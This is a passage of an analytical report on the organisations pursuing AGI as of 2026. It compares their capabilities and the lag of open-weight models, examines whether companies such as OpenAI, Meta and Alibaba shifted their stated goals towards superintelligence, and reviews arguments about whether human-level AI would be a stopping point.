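| Alibaba | Its own business | Many open-weight Qwen models | Near the frontier in April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Open-weight | Outside Arena's top ten in April 2026, before its V4 model |
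| Moonshot | Outside investors, including Alibaba | Open-weight Kimi models | Best open-weight model overall |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Public shareholders since January 2026 | Open-weight GLM models | Best open-weight model on a cybersecurity index |
| ByteDance | Its own business | Best models closed | One model on Epoch AI's 2025 list |
| Mistral | Outside investors, including the Dutch company ASML | Some models open, some closed | Lowest safety grade of the nine |

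The American companies are less separate than they appear in the table. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic and compete with it, and Microsoft has much the same relationship with OpenAI.

Zhipu has an unusually direct claim to be an AGI project. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Zhipu wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the company as having grown out of Tsinghua University and as China's first enterprise dedicated to large AGI models. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Mistral is the doubtful case because it has not made AGI its goal, but it is in the table because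 it meets the compute rule and has a safety grade. The institute's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

### Start-ups founded to build AGI or superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with two colleagues. The company plans only one product, a safe superintelligence. It is the only one of the nine companies for which Aguirre gives no current model, so a count based on released models would leave it out.

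Reflection AI was also founded in 2024, by Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked at DeepMind. They began by building AI that writes software, and in October 2025 they raised $2 billion to develop open-weight frontier models in the United States. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. It hopes to reach superintelligence mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by rewards.

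Other new companies are harder to classify. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 to make AI easier to understand and customise, and more generally capable. Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which is trying to build systems that understand the physical world. He has long argued that human intelligence is not really general, and he objects to the term AGI. Under GCRI's rules, a company's research could qualify it as an AGI project even if it rejected the label, so AMI Labs might well count.

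Nearly all these founders came from OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta, as did the founders of Anthropic and Mistral. *Pathways to AGI* traces several such moves, including those behind xAI and Thinking Machines Lab. As in 2020, there are therefore fewer separate attempts than organisations. Most of the 15 organisations train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, though Silver's and LeCun's are partial exceptions.

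### Government programmes

Companies run all the leading projects. Governments also fund AI development, but usually for purposes other than building AGI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. The model is general-purpose, but the aim was to give Switzerland one of its own. Aramco's model, the only one on Epoch AI's list from a state-controlled company, is similar in this respect.

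The clearest exception is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020 with support from the Chinese state. Its researchers work on general AI by methods other than simply training larger language models. A US congressional commission on relations with China recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to achieve AGI. As in 2020, a secret programme could exist without appearing in public sources.

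Military connections have changed much more since 2020, when they were mostly grants to university groups. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to ban military uses of their models but gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral also seek defence work. All six would probably now have military connections by GCRI's standard. Some American officials have alleged that leading Chinese developers also have military ties, which Alibaba and Zhipu deny.

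### The four largest projects of 2020

Two of the four projects that GCRI rated as large no longer exist. The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, when its ten years of European Union funding ran out. It left behind EBRAINS, a collection of shared data and software for brain research. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and a nonprofit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its simulation work. Neither had come close to a general AI, and both mainly aimed to understand the brain.

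The other two became leaders in the field. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, develops Google's Gemini models. OpenAI, which Fitzgerald and colleagues described as a nonprofit, turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Such a company may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

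The four projects were in the same size band, so nobody could have predicted from their staff numbers which two would succeed. The two that did, DeepMind and OpenAI, differed from the others in having bet on deep learning.

### Projects outside the mainstream

Many of the small projects in GCRI's survey were trying to build AGI from explicit theories of the mind, and some are still running. Wang keeps a list of representative AGI projects, last updated in February 2026, which requires that a project clearly aim at AGI, be very active and have published plenty of technical detail. ChatGPT stands in for all large language models, because Wang considers them similar enough at this level of description. Among the other entries are several that GCRI also counted in 2020:

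- ACT-R is a theory of human cognition in the form of a programming framework. Researchers use it to write models of particular tasks and compare the results with how people perform.
- AERA starts from a small amount of code and builds up models of cause and effect from experience. Its developers say it can improve itself within limits they set.
- Cyc relies on a huge store of common-sense facts that people have written in a formal language.

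Wang's project, NARS, is a reasoning system designed to work with too little knowledge and too few resources. Wang regards this ability as the essence of intelligence. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog has been rebuilding its software as OpenCog Hyperon with support from SingularityNET.

The list shows that these projects still have a place in the research community, but it is weaker evidence of how much work is going on. The entry for ChatGPT still quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-4, a model from 2023, so other entries may also be out of date. Wang also leaves out many recent projects because they have not published enough. None of these systems has shown anything like the range of abilities of a current language model. Wang would object that range is the wrong test, because Wang sees intelligence as how a system adapts when it lacks knowledge. These projects are real attempts to build AGI and belong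 in a count of such projects, but they matter much less to the question of who might soon succeed.

### How concentrated capability is

Few developers are at the very top by any measure, but which companies they are depends on the measure. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest estimated training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is not among them, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

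The most likely explanation is missing data. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, and many of these are the newest leading models. Developers also differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of compute. A ranking by compute is therefore a poor guide to capability.

Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis were all closed, and the next four were all open. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes the open-weight market as much more crowded. So the top few companies have many more developers not far behind them.

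Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had more computing power than any other AI developers in 2025 and 2026, but estimates that these five probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third, though much of it ran other services, such as recommendations, or went to Google's cloud customers. Their AI laboratories together may have used around 15% of the world total. These estimates are rough because developers rarely disclose how many chips they use.

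AI computing power is much more concentrated by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This makes Chinese developers' place near the top of the open-weight rankings more impressive, but it also suggests that they would struggle to match the largest American training runs.

Skilled researchers may be scarcer than chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. It also quotes David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. This is one person's opinion, but if it is roughly right, most of the organisations trying to build AGI depend on a very small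 pool of people, and a few resignations can create a new competitor.

All the capability rankings cover released models only, and outsiders know little about what companies have built since. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) records how well Anthropic's models predict text before the later stages of training. Kaplan published it in response to a similar record from OpenAI, and notes that laboratories rarely share such data. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so it would give only a partial ranking even if every developer published it.

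### How far open-weight developers lag

Most of the developers just behind the leaders release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Raschka measured their lag by counting back to the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

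This lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open-weight model appeared. Lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and the major releases that Raschka lists since then have been 64 to 175 days behind.

The choice of test makes an even larger difference.

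| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on the Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity skills | 6 to 7 months |
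| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows are the most revealing because they come from a single analysis. A public test's questions can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune a model to do well on similar ones. Private tests are harder to prepare for. If open-weight models benefit more from this exposure than closed ones, whether or not their developers intend it, public tests make them look closer to the frontier than they are. Their true lag on unfamiliar work may then be nearer eight months than three. But the two sets of tests may also cover different skills, which could explain part of the difference.

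The evidence on whether the lag is growing is mixed. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the average at three months, compared with four since the start of 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Mozilla's figures point the other way: the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At present closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued for a year, the ratio would be:

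1.74 × 2^(12/5.5 − 12/3.9) ≈ 0.94

A ratio below 1 means open models would by then handle slightly longer tasks than closed ones. A small error in either doubling time would greatly change this result, so it is weak evidence that open models will catch up.

The companies behind open-weight models have changed as well. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key releases from 2023, all from Meta or Mistral, and four from 2026, all from Zhipu or Moonshot. Amazon's Ergo, released in December, is too recent to be included.

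The gap matters to new projects because it determines how good a model they can start from without paying to train their own. Even a model several months behind can be powerful. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 found ways to break into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. But newcomers cannot easily repeat the training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data as fully as the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A start-up can adapt Kimi or GLM within days, but to build the next such model it would still need its own data, chips and experienced researchers.

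## Whether stated goals have moved towards superintelligence

Most of the large developers began by saying that they wanted to build AGI. During 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft all started to describe superintelligence as something they were working towards. This change is easy to overstate, because only statements about what a company is trying to build are direct evidence of its goal. Company leaders also predict what will exist and when, and set conditions, such as safety requirements that a developer should meet first.

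### OpenAI's statements from 2018 to 2026

OpenAI has published more on this subject than most of its competitors. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published the same month as OpenAI's Charter, summed up the company's plan as making machines smarter than people. The Charter never mentions superintelligence, but its definition of AGI requires a system to do better than people at most paid work, so OpenAI has always aimed higher than a typical person's abilities.

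The word "superintelligence" became prominent in 2023. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early that year, called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and said progress would probably continue. In May, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, defined superintelligence in *Governance of superintelligence* as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

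The May 2023 post is mostly predictions and conditions, but near the end Altman, Brockman and Sutskever give two reasons why OpenAI is "building this technology at all". They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought it would be risky and difficult to stop anyone from creating superintelligence. They argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost fell every year and more and more groups were building it, so stopping it might take something like a global surveillance regime. They were clearly counting OpenAI among the builders, more than a year and a half before Altman announced superintelligence as an aim.

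Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level" AI researcher, run it on a very large scale and have it work on the safety of more capable systems. The stated aim was therefore to make superintelligence safe, and the only system OpenAI said it would build for this purpose was a human-level one. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left.

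The clearest change came on 5 January 2025, when Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to turn its aim "beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he went further and called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. He published both essays on his personal blog, but speaks for the company throughout.

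Statements on the company's own website have been more restrained since then. *AI progress and recommendations* (OpenAI, 2025) sets a condition for releasing superintelligent systems, and *Ten years* (OpenAI, 2025), an anniversary essay by Altman, makes a forecast. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) assumes that superintelligence is coming. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists three main goals for the company without using the word "superintelligence". Three months later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The latest statement is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman.

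| Date | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Charter: OpenAI will try to build safe and beneficial AGI | Aim (AGI) |
| Early 2023 | *Planning for AGI and beyond*: progress will probably continue past the first AGI | Prediction |
| 22 May 2023 | *Governance of superintelligence*: possible within ten years; an international authority should inspect the largest efforts | Prediction and condition |
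| 5 July 2023 | *Introducing Superalignment*: superintelligence could arrive this decade; OpenAI will work on aligning it | Prediction, and an aim to make it safe |
| 5 January 2025 | *Reflections*: OpenAI is turning towards superintelligence | Aim |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity*: OpenAI is a superintelligence research company, and humanity is close to building superintelligence | Aim and prediction |
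| 6 November 2025 | *AI progress and recommendations*: nobody should deploy superintelligent systems that they cannot align and control | Condition |
| 11 December 2025 | *Ten years*: "almost certain to build superintelligence" in ten more years | Prediction |
| 6 April 2026 | *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*: policy must change "as we move toward superintelligence" | Prediction |
| 26 April 2026 | *Our principles*: put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible | Aim (AGI) |
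| 8 June 2026 | *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone | Aim (AGI) |
| 6 September 2026 | *An Alien Mind*: research focuses on recursive self-improvement | Aim (a method, with no final level of ability) |
| 30 November 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future*: keep building smarter AI, with limits on superintelligence | Aim with a condition |

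Only Altman's two blog posts state superintelligence as an aim without qualification. The forecast in *Ten years* comes close, because the "we" who are almost certain to build it seems to mean OpenAI, and a company could hardly build superintelligence without intending to. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wrote in November 2026 that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, which makes the stated aim conditional.

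OpenAI's formal mission has been about AGI throughout. Aguirre reported in early 2025 that recent documents had changed the mission from ensuring that AGI benefits everyone to building AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI has used the older wording in at least three statements since December 2025, so any such change did not last.

OpenAI still planned to work on superintelligence in 2026, although some journalists thought it was retreating. TechRadar compared *Our principles* with *The Gentle Singularity* and rightly found that the language had "softened significantly". But in July, according to Fortune (2026), Altman said that superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive" and that he was excited to get to work on it. Pachocki's essay on self-improving AI followed in September.

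### What the other developers say they want

Meta's wording changed the most clearly. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence" and make it widely available. By June 2025, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman*, news had broken that Meta was starting a laboratory to pursue superintelligence. In July's earnings release, Zuckerberg again promised broad access, this time to "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world".

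Microsoft had long relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, gave the company's new superintelligence team the goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI built to serve people and humanity. This goal doesn't specify how capable the AI should be. According to *Pathways to AGI*, Microsoft treats AGI as a step towards something else.

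Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in early 2025 of getting "closer to achieving AGI". That September, he told the company's annual cloud-computing conference that AGI would be only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people and could improve itself. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has aimed for superintelligence from the start. Its founders announced in 2024 that it would have "one goal and one product".

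Google DeepMind's stated goal is still AGI. *Pathways to AGI* quotes the company's definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, has said that Google's agreement to buy DeepMind included pushing forward research into general AI.

Anthropic is harder to place because its leaders avoid the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Dario Amodei talks about "powerful AI", which Aguirre equates with what many people mean by AGI. But the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, notes that Amodei has also compared it to "geniuses in a data center". Such a group, working together, would be far more capable than an ordinary person and closer to the definition of ASI that Genewein and colleagues use. Ben Mann, another Anthropic founder, prefers "transformative AI". His test is whether employers would hire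 an AI agent for a job without knowing it was an AI. AI becomes transformative when it passes this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, which is close to the threshold for AGI in OpenAI's Charter. Anyone looking only for the word "superintelligence" could therefore miss a change in Anthropic's goal.

The table sets the ten organisations side by side: Aguirre's nine, plus Microsoft.

| Organisation | Earlier goal | Later goal | Change |
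|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | Superintelligence (January 2025), with limits (November 2026) | Moved, then added conditions |
| Meta | General intelligence | Personal superintelligence (July 2025) | Moved |
| Alibaba | AGI | ASI (September 2025) | Moved |
| Microsoft | No prominent AGI goal of its own | Humanist superintelligence (November 2025) | Moved |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence (2024) | The same | Began there |
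| Google DeepMind | AGI | AGI | None |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | "Powerful AI" | None in its wording |
| xAI | "A good AGI", to understand the universe | AGI as of early 2025 | None by then |
| DeepSeek | To "explore the essence of AGI" | AGI as of early 2025 | None by then |
| Zhipu | AGI, partly through video-generating AI | AGI as of early 2025 | None by then |

Four of the ten projects moved towards superintelligence, all within an eleven-month period, and a fifth project started with it as its goal. The true share that moved may be higher, because xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu could also have moved since their quoted statements, which date from before Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft changed their wording.

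But the sample also exaggerates the trend. It consists of companies that are large or have famous founders, and Microsoft is included partly because it set up a superintelligence team. Without Microsoft, the share would be three out of nine. Nobody has checked the dozens of smaller projects, and some of them, such as ACT-R and Wang's NARS, have scientific aims that superintelligence would not obviously advance. Among the better-funded companies outside the sample, AMI Labs rejects the term AGI and Mistral has not made AGI its goal.

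A company that wants limits on AI may still aim to go beyond human level. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, on the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and postponed the training of Anthropic's next model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it would stop for good at human level.

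### Whether the companies really raised their aims

If the new wording reflects a real change of aim, the companies' work should have changed too. Meta and Microsoft both set up new teams, and Outlook Business reports that Microsoft was also hiring more researchers and spending more on chips. These steps show a serious effort to build better AI, but not that the companies were aiming higher than before, since a team trying to build AGI would need the same people and equipment.

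Pachocki's essay is better evidence because it describes a trade-off. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but it gives priority to recursive self-improvement and to automating research on AI safety. The work is already well under way. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* gives OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day worked by a human researcher. OpenAI hopes to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can come up with its own questions and run its own experiments.

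A company that wanted to stop at human level would have less reason to focus on self-improving AI, but it might still do so to keep up with its competitors. Pachocki says OpenAI chose this focus because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier", and he doubts that greatly speeding up AI research is right for the field as a whole. Fortune (2026) reports that many AI companies are pursuing self-improving AI, so some of those whose wording never changed may be doing so too.

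Pachocki also describes a night in mid-2023 when early results with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, convinced two OpenAI researchers that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". OpenAI had been betting on more and more computing power since about 2017. So its expectations rose well before January 2025, and Altman's announcement probably made public an ambition that some of its leaders already had.

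### Whether AGI got a new name

Another explanation is that the companies kept roughly the same plans and changed the label. By late 2024 "AGI" had become an awkward term for a distant goal, because some people said AGI had already arrived. Elon Musk argued in court that OpenAI's GPT-4 models were a form of it. The term also had legal consequences, since OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended partly on when OpenAI reached AGI. *Pathways to AGI* suggests that a company could benefit from such a threshold by delaying the announcement or letting the definition drift.

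In December 2024, a month before *Reflections*, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". TIME quotes him as saying that there would then be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". If AGI is near and the world will go on much as before, a company that wants to promise something extraordinary needs a term other than "AGI".

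The definitions make it easy to relabel AGI as superintelligence. Goldman (2026), reporting on OpenAI's industrial policy paper, describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans. Meta's annual report defines it only as AI that surpasses human intelligence. Neither definition is far above the Charter's definition of AGI, and both require far less than outperforming large groups of experts in almost every field. The companies' promises to consumers are even harder to tell apart. Meta wants to give everyone a personal superintelligence, and OpenAI wants to give everyone a personal AGI. Unless Meta's product would be far more capable, the two companies are using different words for much the same thing.

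At least some people at these companies use "AGI" and "superintelligence" for different things, so relabelling does not explain all of the change in stated goals. OpenAI explained in a footnote to its 2023 superalignment announcement that it chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level". Wu likewise treated AGI and ASI as separate stages.

### Whether the new goal is promotion

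Critics of the industry have long argued that talk of AGI is a way to gain money and influence, and their arguments apply at least as well to superintelligence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this criticism most fully. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which makes investors feel they must act before an opportunity disappears and often leads to disappointment, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise today, so attention and investment can continue for much longer.

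Nobody has settled what AGI is for or what would count as achieving it, so its promoters can adjust their claims after a setback. Promoters of a narrowly defined technology with a clear purpose, such as insulin, find it hard to recover if it fails. Belsunces Gonçalves links this flexibility to venture capital, which funds companies long before they make a profit and therefore depends on persuasive stories about future markets. Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also worked as a venture capitalist.

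This theory offers a natural explanation for what happened in 2025. It predicts that companies would start promising something more distant and less well defined as AGI came close enough for people to test claims about it. But some of Altman's promises could be checked. *The Gentle Singularity* predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. Landymore mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The paper is also theoretical. It analyses what AI leaders have said but does not compare them with people who sincerely believed in a technology and did not need investment.

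The AI Now Institute is more concerned with how the goal affects public debate. It describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve any problem can justify almost any expense or harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concerns about AI's effect on the climate by saying that AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. The institute also argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into data centres and chips, which benefits the few companies that already have the most.

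Talk of superintelligence would serve these purposes even better than talk of AGI, because the promised benefits are greater. This is a good reason to discount what companies say about those benefits, but it does not show that they are insincere, because people who really expected to build superintelligence would also need a lot of money. The AI Now Institute adds that warnings about extinction also help the industry, by making its products seem all-powerful. That may be true, but if both promises and warnings count as promotion, no public statement could be evidence against the theory that companies say these things to promote themselves.

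The institute also cites an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey shows how widely experts doubted the companies' forecasts at the time, but not whether executives believed them, and AI has changed a lot since.

The evidence about OpenAI's motives is mixed. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the policy paper came out when OpenAI was facing stronger competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that on 20 January 2025, about two weeks after *Reflections*, Altman tried to calm rumours that the company had secretly achieved AGI. Someone interested only in publicity might have let the rumours spread,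 though a company can also benefit from denying a claim it would soon have to disprove.

### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Public statements alone cannot show which explanation is right, because companies could make the same statements under any of them. How companies use their staff, money and computing power is more informative.

| Evidence | If the aim really changed | If only the label changed | If it is mainly promotion |
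|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | New posts for problems that arise only above human level, such as checking work that no person can understand | The same posts in a renamed team | Much publicity but few new research posts |
| Research agenda | Staff and chips move to new projects, at a cost to others | Projects continue as before | Announced projects receive few resources |
| Training plans | Plans for larger models after the company meets its own definition of AGI | The same plans and tests as before | Plans that companies announce to investors and then drop |
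| Statements to different audiences | The same aim in private, in interviews and in official filings | Different names for systems with the same abilities | Bolder claims in public than in filings, where false statements carry legal risk |

By these tests, OpenAI's interest in going beyond AGI appears to be real and to predate the wording it used in 2025. In 2023 it was already recruiting researchers to work on supervising AI smarter than people, and by 2026 it was giving up possible progress in mathematics to concentrate on self-improving AI. The closure of its superalignment team is harder to interpret. It suggests that OpenAI did not treat the safety of superintelligence as a separate priority for long, but a company could neglect that work and still be trying to build superintelligence.

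Meta passes the test on filings because it told shareholders about superintelligence in documents with legal force. But Meta defines superintelligence so broadly that relabelling probably explains part of the change. Microsoft's annual report for 2026 contained no AGI-related language, even though the company had a superintelligence team. This fits the promotion theory, but Microsoft may have thought the team was too small a part of its business to mention. There is little evidence about Alibaba beyond Wu's speech.

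Training plans would be the most useful evidence, but companies seldom publish them. Until they do, the best test will come when a developer accepts that it has built AGI by its own definition and has to decide whether to train a more capable system.

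## Why human-level AI may or may not be a stopping point

A developer could choose to go beyond human-level AI only if more capable systems were technically possible. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, gave an early argument that they are. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

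This argument begins with a machine already well above human level. It does not explain how a machine only as clever as a person would lead to one. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill that gap. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues in three steps:

1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
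3. Soon after that there will be AI++, which is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for the emerging-technologies institute IEET that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three terms. The published paper does define them, though the comparison with a mouse is hard to turn into a test.

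The second step bears most directly on whether AI would stop at human level. Chalmers defends it by arguing that people will create AI by an extendible method, one they can keep improving to get more intelligent systems. The New Atlantis, which covered a talk by Chalmers in 2009, notes that neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation is such a method. Having more children does not produce more intelligent ones, and a faithful copy of a brain would be about as intelligent as the original. AI developers, however, have repeatedly got better systems by adding computing power, data and training. If they reach human level this way, the second step fails only if the method stops working soon afterwards or something else intervenes. Chalmers's premises do not show how likely that is.

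### What digital systems can do that people cannot

An AI system's code and memory are digital, so developers can copy it, run it faster or move it to better hardware, which nobody can do with a human brain. Genewein and colleagues list six resulting advantages, all of which grow as computers improve. An AI system can take in and produce information very quickly, and current language models read several books in seconds. Its internal processing speeds up with more computing power. It can memorise much of the internet and keep far more in working memory than a person can. Its operators can move it to a better computer, perhaps while it is running. They can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause or restore the copies as needed. The copies can also learn from one another's experience, and identical copies can pool the adjustments that learning makes to their networks.

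These advantages matter even if no single copy is smarter than a person. Suppose a system does a certain kind of research as well as a human expert. If a company ran 20,000 copies, each ten times as fast as a person, the copies would do 200,000 years of expert work in one year, roughly what Genewein and colleagues require of an ASI. This assumes that the work divides well among the copies, which is not true of many problems. The copies may also share blind spots.

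Digital systems also have drawbacks. Analog computation could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world partly because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines without this constraint may never need or acquire such models. Training on human writing seems to give AI at least some of the same abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

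### Four routes beyond human level

The most familiar route beyond human-level AI is to keep scaling up computing power, model size and data, and it is the only route with a long enough record to support forecasts. But computing power achieves little by itself. Exhaustive search fails even in chess because there are too many possible games, and strong chess programs succeed by concentrating on the most promising moves. A current model's performance improves when it reasons for longer, but eventually levels off.

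A second route is to change the method, either by replacing large neural networks, which is almost impossible to forecast, or by adding to them. Adding to them has already worked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, so small gaps mean little, but the pattern suggests that developers can find new ways to improve a system when an older one yields smaller gains.

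AI systems could also become superhuman as a group. Human organisations solve problems that no individual could, and AI organisations might have fewer difficulties in working together. For example, a human chief executive relies on layers of managers because no person can talk to 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could. Human groups also gain from combining different skills, while AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much copies of one system can gain from working together in other ways.

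The last route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI. It could do this by improving the design of AI systems, by producing better training data, or by dividing work among specialists and using the resources saved to add more of them. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a limited example of AI producing its own training data. It became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games, with no change to its design.

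Human-level AI would be a technical stopping point only if all four routes failed at about the same level, since developers could switch from a failed route to another. This is more likely than it sounds, because some obstacles, such as a shortage of chips, would affect every route at once.

### How much computation AI could have

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. And better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third of the previous year's. Multiplying the three gives the annual growth in effective compute:

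1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, which makes the growth over a decade 10^10, or 10 billion times. In principle, for every copy of an AI system that someone can run today, 10 billion copies could run then, which is more than the number of people.

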